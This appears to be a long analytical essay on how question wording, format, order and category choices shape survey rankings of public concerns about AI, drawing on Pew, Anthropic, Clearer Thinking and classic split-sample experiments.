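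A concern about the erosion of human abilities would still have come first in 2025 if Pew had not combined any categories. Dependence alone had 22%, twice as much as any other single category. Job loss would have moved from joint fifth to joint fourth, behind misuse and the difficulty of telling what is real, both at 11%. However, if Pew had combined inaccurate information with misuse, because both often involve deception, the resulting category would have had between 18% and 29%, and could have overtaken the 27% for the erosion of human abilities.

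That merger would be defensible, because many answers could fit either category. One man in his forties wrote that criminals could use AI to fake people's likeness and voice, steal identities and frame innocent people. Pew Research Center's *Americans on the risks, benefits of AI* presents this as an example of misuse. Another researcher might have filed it under deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio), or under privacy because it mentions identity theft. Impersonation was the top concern on Pew's 2024 list, but it has no category of its own in either year's open answers.

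The privacy figures show how much such decisions can alter a result. Pew grouped hacking with privacy in 2021 but with scams and other misuse in 2025. If every misuse answer in 2025 had been about hacking, privacy would have reached 14% under the 2021 categories. As a share of all adults, privacy could therefore have been between about 2% and 8% in 2025, compared with 6% in 2021, so Pew's published figures do not show whether more or fewer people volunteered a privacy concern. Job loss is easier to compare because Pew used much the same category both times.

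### Teenagers in their own words

*How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17, conducted in September and October 2025. Pew first asked them what impact AI would have on society over the next 20 years. The 26% who expected a negative impact (354 teenagers) then gave their main reason.

In Pew Research Center (2026), overreliance and the loss of critical thinking or creativity came first at 34%, followed by job loss at 25%. Misinformation and the difficulty of telling what is real came to 13%, the same share as misuse and threats from AI. The list also includes the environment at 6% and harm to students and schooling at 5%, but it has no category for privacy or bias. One girl's answer, that AI "makes people lazy and takes away jobs", fits both of the top two categories.

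The teenagers' answers make it more likely that dependence is a common spontaneous worry, and that it did not come first among adults merely because of the earlier questions. None of the published questions that teenagers answered beforehand mentions people losing skills. But Pew has not released some of the survey's questions, so the teenagers may have seen others on related subjects.

These teenagers cited job loss much more often than the adults who answered in June (25% compared with 9%). The 20-year horizon may be part of the reason, since today's teenagers will look for work in that period. Adults rating the risks of AI had no set time frame and could think of harms already under way. The gap could also reflect a real difference between generations, but the two surveys differ too much to tell.

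Overreliance led jobs by nine points, but the order of these top two worries is not certain because there were only 354 answers. After weighting, the margin of error on the lead could be as much as ten points if hardly anybody mentioned both. Of all teenagers, about 9% expected a negative impact and wrote about overreliance, while between 6% and 7% expected one and wrote about jobs.

### Worries about machine learning before chatbots

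People already worried about relying too much on machines when few had heard of machine learning. Alongside the 2016 interviews described earlier, Ipsos MORI held a public dialogue for the Royal Society. In a public dialogue, organisers explain a subject to a small number of people and then listen to them discuss it at length. The aim is to learn what people think once they know something about it, so the results do not show how common each view is.

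Digital Watch's *UK Royal Society calls for careful stewardship over machine learning* lists four concerns from this work. People worried that machine learning systems could cause harm, for example in accidents with driverless cars. They also worried that the systems could replace people at work, make services less personal, and narrow people's choices by steering them towards certain products. DataEthics notes that the theme of replacement also covered over-reliance.

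These themes have no percentages, so their order is not a ranking, but they still show what people discussed before chatbots became common. Job loss, dependence and the loss of human contact all came up in Pew's later surveys. Physical accidents mostly did not; in 2025, only 2% of the adults who explained their high risk rating mentioned safety. Misinformation is missing from the 2017 themes but came second among adults in 2025.

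The format may account for some of this. Few participants likely had opinions about machine learning beforehand, so much of what they discussed probably depended on the examples they were given. A group that has just learned about driverless cars will naturally talk about crashes. Pew's respondents got only a one-sentence description of AI and had to draw on what they had seen or heard elsewhere.

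### Interviews with 81,000 Claude users

In December 2025 Anthropic invited users of its chatbot Claude to an interview about their hopes and fears for AI. Over seven days, 80,508 people in 159 countries took part, according to The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want*. An AI system conducted the interviews, asking everyone a set list of questions and then choosing follow-ups based on the answers, according to Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*. Claude sorted each person's concerns into as many categories as applied.

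DIGIT, a technology news site, reports that the interviewees' most common concern was unreliability (26.7%), followed by jobs and the economy (22.3%) and autonomy and agency (21.9%). Next came cognitive atrophy, the loss of mental skills through disuse (16.3%), then governance (14.7%), misinformation (13.6%), and surveillance and privacy (13.1%). About 11% had no concerns.

Who took part probably explains much of why unreliability ranked first in Anthropic's interviews. People who use a chatbot for work have to deal with its errors and may have to explain them to a client or manager. Among the American adults who explained their high risk rating in 2025, only 3% mentioned AI mistakes. Anthropic's interviewees were users of a single company's product who had agreed to talk to it about AI, so people who avoid chatbots out of distrust or fear were largely absent, and the percentages do not describe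 the public of any country.

The figures are hard to compare with Pew's for several other reasons. Pew put its open-ended questions only to people who had already expressed a negative view, whereas Anthropic counted everyone it interviewed. Follow-up questions also bring out worries that people would not bother to type into a box. AI Native Landscape, a website that summarises AI research, gives an average of 2.3 concerns per person for Anthropic's interviews. In Pew's 2025 survey, the people who wrote an answer averaged about 1.3 categories each. Interviews can therefore produce higher percentages for most concerns even when people are no more worried.

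The ranking also depends on how the concerns are categorized. Anthropic separated autonomy from cognitive atrophy, although both can include the fear of letting AI do one's thinking. A combined category would cover between 21.9% and 38.2% of interviewees, depending on how many raised both concerns, and would rank above unreliability if it covered more than 26.7%. Whether combining them would be fair is unclear, because a person worried about autonomy might mean relying too much on a chatbot or having no say when an employer introduces one. Claude users may therefore be closer to the American public in their concern about dependence than the two rankings suggest.

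AI Native Landscape points out another weakness, which is that one company's model both conducted the interviews and coded the answers. If Claude tends to misread a certain kind of answer, it could ask the wrong follow-up question and then put the reply in the wrong category. Checking only the coding would not reveal that the follow-up question was wrong. People may also be more polite about AI when an AI is interviewing them.

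In a separate analysis of the same interviews, Anthropic had Claude look for passages in which people indicated that AI put their own role at risk. This is narrower than "jobs and economy", which can include a retired teacher's worry about mass unemployment. The same 80,508 conversations can therefore produce two accurate figures for worry about jobs, depending on whether the coder counts fears for other people's work.

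## Experiments that change the question

Pew's and Anthropic's surveys differ in format, wording, date and sample, so comparing them can't show how much any one of these matters. A split-sample experiment can isolate the effect of the question. The pollster divides a single sample at random and gives each group a different version. The groups should otherwise be alike, so a gap too large to be due to chance must come from the question. Most of the best-known split-sample experiments aren't about AI, but they test the same formats that pollsters use to rank worries about it.

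### Listed problems and volunteered ones

In 1987 the sociologists Howard Schuman and Jacqueline Scott published an experiment in *Science* that asked Americans to name the most important problem facing the country, a question pollsters have used since the 1930s. One group answered in their own words. The other group saw a list of four problems that people rarely mention (energy shortages, the quality of public schools, legal abortion and pollution) but could name a different one. About 2% of the first group named one of the four, compared with 60% of the second.

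A list can also hide a worry that many people have. Martin (2006), in *Survey Questionnaire Construction*, describes an earlier experiment by Schuman and Stanley Presser with the same question. They based their list on answers to a previous open-ended survey, the usual way to make sure a list covers what people care about. Just as interviewing began, a long cold spell made people fear an energy shortage. One in five of those who answered in their own words named food or energy shortages, but only one person did among those who chose from the list, which had no such option.

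Martin's explanation is that people treat a survey as a conversation and try to give the kind of answer the questioner seems to want. They assume that one of the listed options is right, so they seldom volunteer anything else. The list also reminds them of problems they would not have thought of themselves. Asking people to pick one harm from a list therefore produces too many answers that are on the list and too few that are not.

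Listing the answers does not always change their order, however. After the 2008 presidential election, Pew asked voters which one issue had mattered most to their vote. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* reports that 35% volunteered the economy, while 58% chose it when it was one of five listed issues. The other four issues also did at least slightly better when listed. Of the open answers, 43% fell outside the five issues, compared with 8% when people heard the list.

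The economy came first in both versions. Excluding people who gave no answer, it had 35 of the 57 percentage points that went to the five issues in the open version (61%) and 58 of 92 in the version with a list (63%). The list made all five issues look more important but hardly changed the economy's standing among them. Schuman and Scott got a far more distorted result because they deliberately left out the problems people were most likely to name.

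The label on an option can change the ranking too. In January 2002, Pew asked half of a sample whether domestic or foreign policy deserved more of President Bush's attention, and domestic policy won by 52% to 34%. For the other half, Pew replaced "foreign policy" with "the war on terrorism", which won by 52% to 33%. The war on terrorism drew more people than foreign policy, although it was only one part of foreign policy. It was concrete, and the attacks of September 2001 had happened four months earlier.

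If a pollster splits "privacy" into surveillance, hacking and data sales, one of the three might therefore be vivid enough to attract more people than the broad category would have. "Bias in decisions made by AI", which came last on Pew's 2024 list, might likewise attract more people if it were worded as "AI rejecting qualified job applicants because of their race".

Geer (1991), in *Do Open-Ended Questions Measure "Salient" Issues?*, concluded from an experiment that open-ended answers, on balance, reflect people's important concerns rather than just whatever was on their minds that day. If that also holds for AI, the frequent mentions of dependence in Pew's 2025 survey deserve some weight, even though many people with other serious worries will not have written them down.

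### The country today or the world in the future

Yeager, Larson and colleagues (2011), in *Measuring Americans’ Issue Priorities*, kept the question open-ended but varied the place and time it asked about. Their first experiment ran in September 2009, when unemployment was high. The 906 participants belonged to an online panel whose recruiters had visited randomly chosen homes and offered free laptops and internet access. Each participant answered one of four versions of the question, and the researchers counted the first problem each person named. The table gives the percentages for five of the problems.

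| First problem named | The country today | The world today | The world in the future | The world in the future, if nothing is done |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Economy or unemployment | 49 | 32 | 21 | 10 |
| Global warming or the environment | 1 | 7 | 14 | 25 |
| Health care | 11 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Terrorism | 2 | 6 | 6 | 10 |
| Poverty or hunger | 2 | 9 | 7 | 3 |

The economy led the environment by 48 points in the first version and trailed it by 15 in the last. A telephone experiment with 1,005 adults that November gave much the same result. In that experiment, the economy fell from 54% in the first version to 16% in the last, while the environment rose from 2% to 21%. Everyone in the telephone survey answered both questions, but the researchers used only the first answer because it could influence the second.

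Yeager and colleagues added "if nothing is done to stop it" because some people may think a problem is extremely serious but expect society to solve it. Ordinary questions about concern don't separate these two judgments. Someone who expects strict privacy laws could say they are "not too concerned" about AI and personal data, but still believe it would be a disaster to have no such laws. The instructions were clearer for the panel of AI experts described earlier, who rated each risk assuming no new safeguards.

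A third experiment separated the effects of the changes by randomly assigning 3,486 people to twelve versions of the question. Asking about the world instead of the country lowered the share naming the economy by 17 percentage points. Asking about the future instead of today lowered it by 14, and adding "if nothing is done to stop it" lowered it by 7. Replacing "important" with "serious" made no detectable difference.

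The researchers found no sign that the effect of one change depended on the others, provided that the effects are measured in odds. The odds of an answer are the share of people who give it divided by the share who don't. About 51% named the economy in the traditional version, which gives odds of 0.51 ÷ 0.49, or 1.04. The three changes multiplied the odds by 0.42, 0.51 and 0.68:

1.04 × 0.42 × 0.51 × 0.68 = 0.15.

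Odds of 0.15 correspond to a share of 13%, and the actual shares in the two versions with all three changes were 11% and 13%. The same changes multiplied the odds for the environment by about 20, enough to move it from 1% of answers to first place. Asking about the world today, or about the country's future without the "if nothing is done" phrase, left the environment at 6% or less. It drew level with the economy only when the question asked about both the world and the future.

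The participants in this third experiment came from an opt-in panel, and only 2.1% of the people invited took part, but the effects of the wording were about the same size as in the two random samples. A panel can give a good estimate of the effect of changing a question even when it gives a poor estimate of how many people worry, because the comparison is between people from the same panel.

Questions about AI also differ in the place and period they cover. Pew has asked about "daily life", about society as a whole and, in a survey of teenagers, about the next 20 years. By analogy with the environment, a question about the world's distant future might lead more people to name loss of control, while one about the country today might lead more to name scams or layoffs. The analogy is far from certain, because in 2009 most Americans had heard for years that global warming was a future threat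 to the whole world, and they may not have such a settled idea of when and where AI will do harm.

### Ticking a list or answering every item

Anthropic's respondents ticked the harms that concerned them, while Pew's had to rate each one. The closest experiments compare a tick list with yes-or-no questions about the same items. Smyth, Dillman and colleagues (2006) reported 16 such comparisons in *Comparing Check-All and Forced-Choice Question Formats in Web Surveys*. "Forced choice" here means that people must answer yes or no for every item, not choose between two items.

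People tend to say yes to significantly more items when asked about each one than they tick on a list, according to Smyth, Christian and Dillman (2008), who cite the 2006 experiments and work by two other teams. Nicolaas, Campanelli and colleagues, summarising this research in *Revisiting “yes/no” versus “check all that apply”*, write that Smyth's teams prefer the yes-or-no format because they think it makes people consider the questions more deeply. Someone given a list can tick a few items that seem to make a reasonable answer and move on, so an empty box may mean that the person isn't worried, isn't sure, or never read the item.

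Pew Research Center ran its own test in 2019 and concluded that making people answer each item tends to give more accurate results than tick lists, especially on sensitive subjects. It now generally avoids tick lists.

The size of the effect varies widely. MeasuringU's *Comparing Select-All-That-Apply with Two Yes/No Item Formats* reports an average gap of 7.3 percentage points in Pew's test, 3.1 in MeasuringU's own experiment and 24 in the one by Nicolaas and colleagues. Those experiments presented the yes-or-no questions as a series. When researchers put the questions together in a grid, the gaps were below two points.

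The tick-box format therefore probably accounts for some of the gap between Anthropic's figures and Pew's. But that gap reached 40 points for misinformation, more than any of these experiments found, so other differences probably matter too. One is that Pew offered the answer "somewhat concerned", which is easier to choose than a plain yes.

An average gap also can't explain a change in the ranking, because the order would stay the same if ticking lowered the figure for every harm by ten points. The earlier suggestion that ticking favours some harms over others is still a reasonable guess, but average gaps can't confirm it.

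### The order of items and questions

People tend to choose items near the top of a list when they read it, but more often choose items near the end when they hear it over the phone. If the order is fixed, a harm could therefore be chosen more often because of its position, especially on a list as long as Anthropic's, which has twenty items.

Shuffling the items, as Pew did in 2024, deals with that problem but not with the influence of the other harms on the list. Martin notes that people adjust a rating scale to fit the range of things they have to rate. Adding Mother Teresa to a list of public figures rated on their morals, for example, would probably lower everyone else's ratings. An item on human extinction might likewise lower the ratings of other harms, such as biased hiring software, by making them look minor. Pew's seven items included nothing so extreme, and adding such an item could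 lower the percentages for all seven, perhaps by different amounts.

Earlier questions can push answers in either direction. In December 2008, 78% of Americans told Pew they were dissatisfied with the way things were going in the country, but 88% said so when the question came straight after one about President Bush's performance. In another experiment that year, 66% said Republican leaders should work with Barack Obama. The figure rose to 81% among people who had just been asked whether Democratic leaders should work with Republicans, presumably because they wanted to apply the same standard to both parties.

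People may also leave out of an answer what they have already covered. For example, those who have just rated their marriage sometimes take a question about life in general to mean the rest of their life. Pew's 2024 respondents answered several questions about AI and jobs before rating their concern about job loss. Those questions could have raised the concern by bringing layoffs to mind, or lowered it if people felt they had already given their views on jobs. We can't tell what effect the questions had, because Pew didn't ask a random half of respondents to rate the concerns first.

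The direction of order effects is clearer for open-ended questions. Pew Research Center says that people answering them are much more likely to mention ideas from earlier related questions, so it generally puts open-ended questions on subjects like national problems near the start of a survey. This supports the earlier suspicion that the order of Pew's questions in June 2025 led people to mention some themes more often and jobs and privacy less often, though it doesn't show by how much.

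### "AI", "machine learning" and other names

Langer and colleagues tested whether it matters that researchers use different names for much the same technology. In their first experiment, participants read one of ten terms: algorithm, automated system, artificial intelligence, computer, computer program, decision support system, machine learning, technical system, robot or sophisticated statistical model. They got no further description, so any difference in their answers had to come from what the term brought to mind. They rated the system on six properties, including how complex, familiar and humanlike it seemed and whether people could control it. They also judged whether such systems or humans were better at various tasks, such as diagnosing disease.

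In the second experiment, Langer and colleagues reused an earlier researcher's stories about an "algorithm" that assigned work, set schedules, chose job applicants or evaluated employees, but replaced "algorithm" with other terms. The earlier researcher had asked people how fair they found the algorithm and how much they trusted it. The name affected how complex people thought the systems were and how much they trusted them. Lower trust could plausibly go with more worry about bias or loss of control, but neither experiment measured worry.

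Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 test of four terms, mentioned earlier, gives a better idea of what people picture when they hear each term. For five of the ten applications, the table shows the percentage of people who thought the application used the technology named. The figures are from *Appendix B* to their report, and each column is based on a separate group of about 500 people.

| Application | AI | Machine learning | Automation | Robotics |
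|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Virtual assistants | 63 | 59 | 67 | 45 |
| Google Search | 36 | 45 | 52 | 22 |
| Film and book recommendations | 28 | 38 | 45 | 18 |
| Driverless cars and trucks | 56 | 53 | 68 | 60 |
| Industrial robots | 40 | 37 | 65 | 68 |

"AI" and "machine learning" gave similar results for assistants, vehicles and factory robots. But people were about ten points more likely to connect machine learning than AI with Google Search and with recommendations. The margin of error on those gaps is about six points before weighting. Both services learn from what people search for, watch and buy, so a question about "machine learning" might make people think of personal data somewhat more often than one about "AI", while "automation" might make them think of factories and lost jobs. Zhang and Dafoe didn't test either possibility.

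The finding that the name made no detectable difference to whether people wanted careful management is weaker than it looks. Between 81% and 85% agreed with each version of the statement, which left little room for the name to make a difference, and hardly anyone would argue for careless management. People also tend somewhat to agree with whatever statement a pollster puts to them. A question that divided opinion more evenly would have been a stricter test.

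Zhang and Dafoe asked whether automation and AI would create more jobs than they eliminate, and varied the time frame: in general, or within 10, 20 or 50 years. The answers did not differ significantly between time frames. Yeager's results might have led one to expect a clear effect, so findings about one subject may not carry over to another.

In the same survey, respondents rated thirteen challenges in governing AI by how likely each was to affect people and how important it was to manage. They rated surveillance, fake and harmful online content, cyber attacks and data privacy highest, ahead of unemployment caused by technology.

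### An experiment nobody seems to have run

More recent experiments on opinion about AI have varied, for example, the length of a risk's description or the news text that people read beforehand. None published by late 2026 appears to have asked randomly assigned groups from one sample about the same AI harms in different formats, which would test whether format changes the ranking. The claim that question format explains much of the disagreement between Pew and Anthropic therefore rests on comparisons between surveys and on experiments about other subjects.

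The experiment would not need to be large. In Verasight's rating battery, job loss was four points behind misinformation, and in Anthropic's survey it was twelve points ahead, a swing of 16 points. Suppose a pollster gave 1,000 people a battery and another 1,000 a tick list with exactly the same wording, and that 40% of each group were worried about only one of the two harms. The margin of error on job loss's lead would be about 3.9 points in each group. The margin on the difference between the two leads would be

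√(3.9² + 3.9²) ≈ 5.5 points.

Weighting would raise this a little, but a true swing of 16 points would still be easy to detect. If the swing were five points, format would be only a small part of the explanation. A third group could answer in their own words, and a fourth could pick the one harm that worries them most. Neither Pew nor Anthropic has asked the public which of these harms worries them most.

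### Five surveys with five different questions

Without such an experiment, the best alternative is to compare good surveys that ask about AI in different ways. Roser compared five 2026 surveys of Americans' overall view of AI, by Pew, Gallup, Quinnipiac, the Annenberg Public Policy Center and Ipsos. All five used probability samples, ranging from 1,320 to 3,488 adults. In every survey, more people were negative about AI than positive.

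The size of the majority depended a lot on which answers were offered. In Pew's survey, 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% took the middle option. Gallup also offered a middle option and found 9% positive. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 55% expected AI to do more harm and 34% more good. The negative shares in the Pew and Quinnipiac surveys differ by only 3 points, while the positive shares differ by 25. A middle option may mostly attract people who are mildly positive and would otherwise have said so.

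That reading could easily be wrong, because the two surveys differ in more than the middle option. A person can expect AI to do more good than harm, for example by improving medicine, without being excited about it. Quinnipiac interviewed people by telephone in March, whereas Pew surveyed an online panel in June. The five surveys span nearly seven months, during which opinion could have changed. None of these differences would matter if one pollster had given the middle option to a random half of a sample.

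The comparison better supports the conclusion that Roser draws from it. If clever wording could produce any result, five pollsters with five questions would be unlikely to agree on which side is larger. Schuman (2012), in *Comment on David Moore's "What Single Polls and Their Marginals Tell Us"*, calls the belief that wording can produce any result "survey cynicism". He is just as critical of "survey fundamentalism", the habit of taking percentages as a literal picture of public opinion. But Roser's comparison shows agreement only on the balance between negative and positive views. The five surveys could still rank job loss, privacy and misinformation differently.

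Roser also reports that the ratio of concerned to excited Americans in Pew's surveys grew from about two to one in 2021 to more than five to one in 2026. Pew treats the two results as one trend, but the question's wording changed. In 2021 Pew briefly defined the technology first and then asked about AI "computer programs", whereas the later version simply names AI.

A well-known pair of questions shows how much a change of wording can matter. The University of Michigan's *When to trust the polls* (2002) reports that 75% of Americans in 1940 would not "allow" public speeches against democracy, but only 54% would "forbid" them. By 1975 the figures were 46% and 23%. Either wording shows a drop of about 30 points, but comparing the 1940 answers about allowing with the 1975 answers about forbidding would show a drop of 52 points, and comparing the 1940 answers about forbidding with the 1975 answers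 about allowing would show a drop of 8. Pew's change of wording probably mattered much less, since both versions name artificial intelligence and offer the same answers, but Roser's comparison cannot measure its effect.

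## What lies behind a concern rating

Someone who answers "very concerned" about AI and job loss may think layoffs are likely, think they would be terrible, find the thought upsetting, or just dislike AI. Risk researchers often work with the first two judgments. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026), for example, defines risk as a combination of how probable a harmful event is and how serious its consequences would be. Survey questions about concern typically don't measure probability and seriousness separately, so two harms can get the same rating for different reasons.

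### Dread and unfamiliarity

In *Perception of Risk*, the psychologist Paul Slovic (1987) reviewed studies in which people rated dozens of hazards, such as nuclear power, pesticides and bicycles, on many characteristics. Many of these characteristics were correlated, and two dimensions accounted for most of the differences between hazards. *Dread* is high for hazards that seem uncontrollable, catastrophic or fatal, or that harm some people while others get the benefits. *Unfamiliarity*, which Slovic calls "unknown risk", is high for hazards that are new, hard to observe, or slow to show their effects.

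Dread was the better predictor of how risky people thought a hazard was and how strictly they wanted the government to regulate it. Experts' ratings followed the expected number of deaths more closely. In one comparison of 30 activities and technologies, two groups of laypeople ranked nuclear power riskiest, while experts ranked it 20th.

Slovic's two dimensions suggest how people might rate the AI harms in today's surveys, although the hazards he studied did not include them. Loss of control should score high on both, because it is new and could be catastrophic, and by definition people cannot stop it. Job loss is easy to observe and familiar from recessions and earlier automation, but it should still cause some dread, since workers often have little say and the gains may go to somebody else. Misuse of personal data is rarely fatal but hard to observe, and a victim may learn of it only years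 later. If dread matters most, loss of control should come first, with job loss and privacy below it in no obvious order.

### Likelihood, risk and benefit

In a German study, *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) asked separately about several of the judgments that a concern rating might combine. They surveyed 1,100 members of an online panel, chosen to resemble the German population in age, gender, education and other traits. Each person saw a random 15 of 71 short statements about what AI will do or be in ten years, and rated how likely each was to come true, how much personal risk it carried, how useful it would be, and how positive or negative they felt about it.

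The table shows average ratings for eight of the statements on a scale from −100 to +100. The figures are not percentages of people.

| In ten years, AI ... | Likelihood | Personal risk | Benefit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| is misused by criminals | 68 | 68 | −27 |
| supervises our private life | 56 | 67 | −28 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | 18 | 57 | −24 |
| destroys many jobs | 46 | 49 | −14 |
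| destroys humanity | −20 | 42 | −29 |
| prefers certain groups of people | 13 | 38 | −21 |
| makes society lazy | 27 | 38 | −22 |
| independently drives automobiles | 69 | 36 | 22 |

On average, people rated loss of control as riskier than job loss, as expected if dread raises perceived risk, but less risky than surveillance of private life. About 230 people rated each statement. Given the spread of their answers, the margin of error is about 7 points for each average and 10 points for the difference between two averages. Surveillance clearly ranks above job loss, but it is uncertain whether loss of control falls between them.

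Across the 71 statements, Brauner and colleagues found no significant relationship between how likely people thought a development was and how risky they thought it was (a correlation of 0.15, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). People thought driverless cars were the most likely development but rated their risk as only average. They thought AI was unlikely to administer justice, but rated that among the riskiest developments.

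The wording of the risk question may explain much of this result. According to *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (2024), which used the same 71 statements in Germany and China, the question was about the personal risk if a statement came true. Respondents had to set likelihood aside, which an ordinary question about concern doesn't require. So the result doesn't show that likelihood is irrelevant to worry.

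People also did not strictly follow the instruction to assume the harm had happened, if they understood it that way. Anyone who assumes that AI has destroyed humanity should give the highest possible rating for personal risk, but the average was only 42. Some people may have given a low rating because they didn't believe it would happen, and others may have rated how the statement made them feel. A low rating for an extreme harm can therefore reflect disbelief, despite such an instruction.

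Risk was more closely related to benefit. The riskier a statement seemed, the less useful people thought it would be (a correlation of −0.52). Alhakami and Slovic reported the same pattern for other technologies in 1994. The pattern is a little odd, because people accept many risky things, such as surgery, only because they are useful. One explanation is that people base both judgments on their overall feeling about a technology, so someone who dislikes AI sees it as more dangerous and less useful.

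Brauner and colleagues could predict the average feeling about a statement very accurately from its risk and benefit:

feeling ≈ 0.012 − 0.490 × risk + 0.672 × benefit + 0.138 × risk × benefit.

The statement "Destroys many jobs" had a risk rating of 0.487 and a benefit rating of −0.136 on a scale from −1 to 1. From these, the formula gives an average feeling of −0.33, and the actual average was −0.335. Across all 71 statements, the formula accounts for 96% of the differences in average feeling. This figure is less impressive than it sounds, because averaging removes most of the disagreement between individuals, and because "useful" and "positive" would be hard to tell apart in a quick survey.

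A single rating can also be a poor guide to what people want done. Loss of control did not have the highest risk rating, but when Brauner and colleagues asked for the most important aim of AI governance, 45% chose human control and supervision, easily the most popular answer. Another 12% chose data protection, and 5% chose fairness and non-discrimination.

### Sixteen concerns in one survey

If a feeling about AI in general affects each answer, people who worry about one harm should usually worry about the others. Clearer Thinking, a website about reasoning and decision-making, tested this in October 2025 with 403 Americans from an opt-in panel. They rated 16 concerns, shown in random order, from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned").

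Travis M. reports in *Study Report* that misinformation had the highest average concern rating, followed by scams and manipulation, and then the use of AI for authoritarian control. Job loss was fourth, followed by concentration of power, autonomous weapons, giving up more and more control to AI, ideological bias, plagiarism, bias and discrimination, inequality, and people secretly using AI. Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, was only 13th, ahead of low-quality content, relationships with AI, and suffering by AI systems themselves. Every concern except AI suffering averaged above 2, the rating for "somewhat concerned".

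The list had no general item on privacy. The item on authoritarian control, which ranked third, combined surveillance with manipulation and the suppression of freedoms, so its rank doesn't measure concern about privacy alone. Dread again predicts only part of the order. Autonomous weapons ranked sixth, but the two items closest to loss of control ranked seventh and 13th, both below job loss, possibly because superintelligence seems too speculative to worry about. Travis M. suggests much the same about AI suffering.

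Job loss also ranked below misinformation when Pew and Verasight asked people to rate each concern, but above it in Anthropic's survey a few weeks later. The Clearer Thinking result is further evidence that job loss ranks lower when people have to rate every item.

The exact order is uncertain. Travis M. notes that among the lower-ranked items, only job loss has a 95% confidence interval (the range that allows for chance in sampling) that overlaps with any of the top three. But overlapping intervals don't necessarily mean a tie, because the same people rated both items. If ratings of each item had a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1.2, a gap of about 0.12 between two items would exceed its margin of error, but their intervals would overlap until the gap reached about 0.23.

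Clearer Thinking also asked how worried people were about AI's overall effects. 55% of respondents gave one of the two highest answers for society, and 35% did for their own lives. 43% gave a higher rating for society than for themselves, 2.4% did the reverse, and the rest gave equal ratings. The German ratings show a similar difference for jobs, with a risk rating of 49 for "destroys many jobs" and 15 for "threatens my professional future".

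### Do longer descriptions raise concern?

Clearer Thinking randomly assigned 200 people to read a one-sentence definition of each concern and another 203 to read the definition plus a longer description with examples. The longer description of scams, for instance, described criminals who clone a child's voice and ask the parents for money. Average concern was 0.14 higher in the group with the longer descriptions, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

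Travis M. concludes that the extra information made no difference. The experiment was too small to show that. Travis M. gives no standard deviation for people's average scores, but a quarter of people averaged 2 or less and half averaged no more than 2.63, which suggests about 0.9 if the scores are roughly bell-shaped. The margin of error on the difference would then be

1.96 × 0.9 × √(1/200 + 1/203) ≈ 0.18.

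The true effect could therefore plausibly be anywhere from a decrease of 0.04 to an increase of 0.32. With groups of this size, the researchers had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.25, equivalent to one person in four moving up a full step on every item, but only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a true effect of 0.14.

The experiment makes it unlikely that longer descriptions raise average concern by half a point or more. But the ranking could change even if the average over all 16 items hardly does. Vivid examples might raise concern about scams, for instance, and leave concern about job loss unchanged. Comparing the two groups' rankings would be more useful, although it would need a larger sample.

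### How general worry affects a ranking

Every pair of the 16 concerns was positively correlated, and the average correlation was 0.48. People who were worried about plagiarism, for example, tended to be worried about autonomous weapons as well. Travis M. also ran a factor analysis, a method that looks for a small number of underlying tendencies behind many answers, and found that a single factor accounted for about half of the variation. The two results are largely the same finding. If 16 items all have a correlation of 0.48 with each other, one common factor will account for about

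(1 + 15 × 0.48) ÷ 16 = 51%

of the variation. This common factor is what general AI worry looks like in survey data. It may not be pure worry, though, because some people choose high answers on any scale, and that habit would also make the items correlate.

General worry about AI can raise the percentage for every concern in a survey, so that a few people determine the ranking. Suppose 100 people rate job loss and misuse of personal data. Seventy are highly worried about both, and 20 are only somewhat worried about both. Of the other ten, six are highly worried only about job loss and four only about personal data. Job loss ranks first, with 76% highly worried about it and 74% about misuse of personal data.

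Then a year of bad news about AI makes the 20 mildly worried people highly worried about everything. Job loss rises to 96% and misuse of data to 94%. The public has become much more worried, but the ranking and the two-point gap are the same. If instead two of the six people who worried only about job loss had switched to worrying only about misuse of data, misuse of data would have ranked first by 76% to 74%.

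Real answers are less uniform than this. If ratings of two harms correlate at 0.48 and half of a sample is highly worried about each, roughly a third of people will be highly worried about only one of them. That is enough people to produce large and reliable gaps, such as the one between impersonation and job loss in Pew's 2024 survey. But when two concerns are nearly tied, as job loss and bias were, their order depends on a small imbalance among the people who rate them differently.

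Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026), in *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, reanalysed the answers of 5,255 people in that Pew survey. They used six of the seven concerns and three questions about people's general view of AI, its trustworthiness and its regulation. Their method, latent class analysis, sorts people into groups with similar patterns of answers. They settled on four:

| Group | Share of adults | Typical answer to the six concerns |
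|---|---:|---|
| Extreme Alarm | 29% | "Extremely concerned" |
| Concerned Pragmatists | 43% | "Very concerned" |
| Moderate Skeptics | 18% | "Somewhat concerned" |
| AI Ambivalent | 11% | Mixed, with many low answers |

Rafe and colleagues regard these groups as distinct types of people rather than points on a single scale of worry. The groups do differ in other respects, such as how much they trust AI, but on the six concerns they look very much like points on a single scale. No group is alarmed about job loss but relaxed about privacy, or the reverse.

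Concern also varies by harm within a group. Even in the most alarmed group, 94% were extremely concerned about impersonation and about misuse of personal information, compared with 74% about job loss. General worry therefore explains much of the difference between people, but some harms rank above others because of something about the harms themselves.

That general worry may not be specific to AI. The Extreme Alarm group also gave the most serious ratings to all six local driving hazards in the survey, including speeding, drunk driving and phone use at the wheel. The differences were small, with the largest gap between groups about a quarter of a point on a three-point scale. Rafe and colleagues see this as support for the theory that people's broader worldviews shape how they view many risks. The pattern would also fit a simpler explanation, that some people prefer strong answers.

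Demographic traits are poor predictors of general worry about AI. Rafe and colleagues found that these traits explained little about which group a person belonged to. In the Clearer Thinking survey, traits such as age, income, education and politics together accounted for only 8% of the differences in average concern. Conservatives were somewhat less worried about two items, inequality and bias. A trait can therefore affect how concerns rank even if it has no detectable effect on overall worry.

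### Named harms and everyday scenarios

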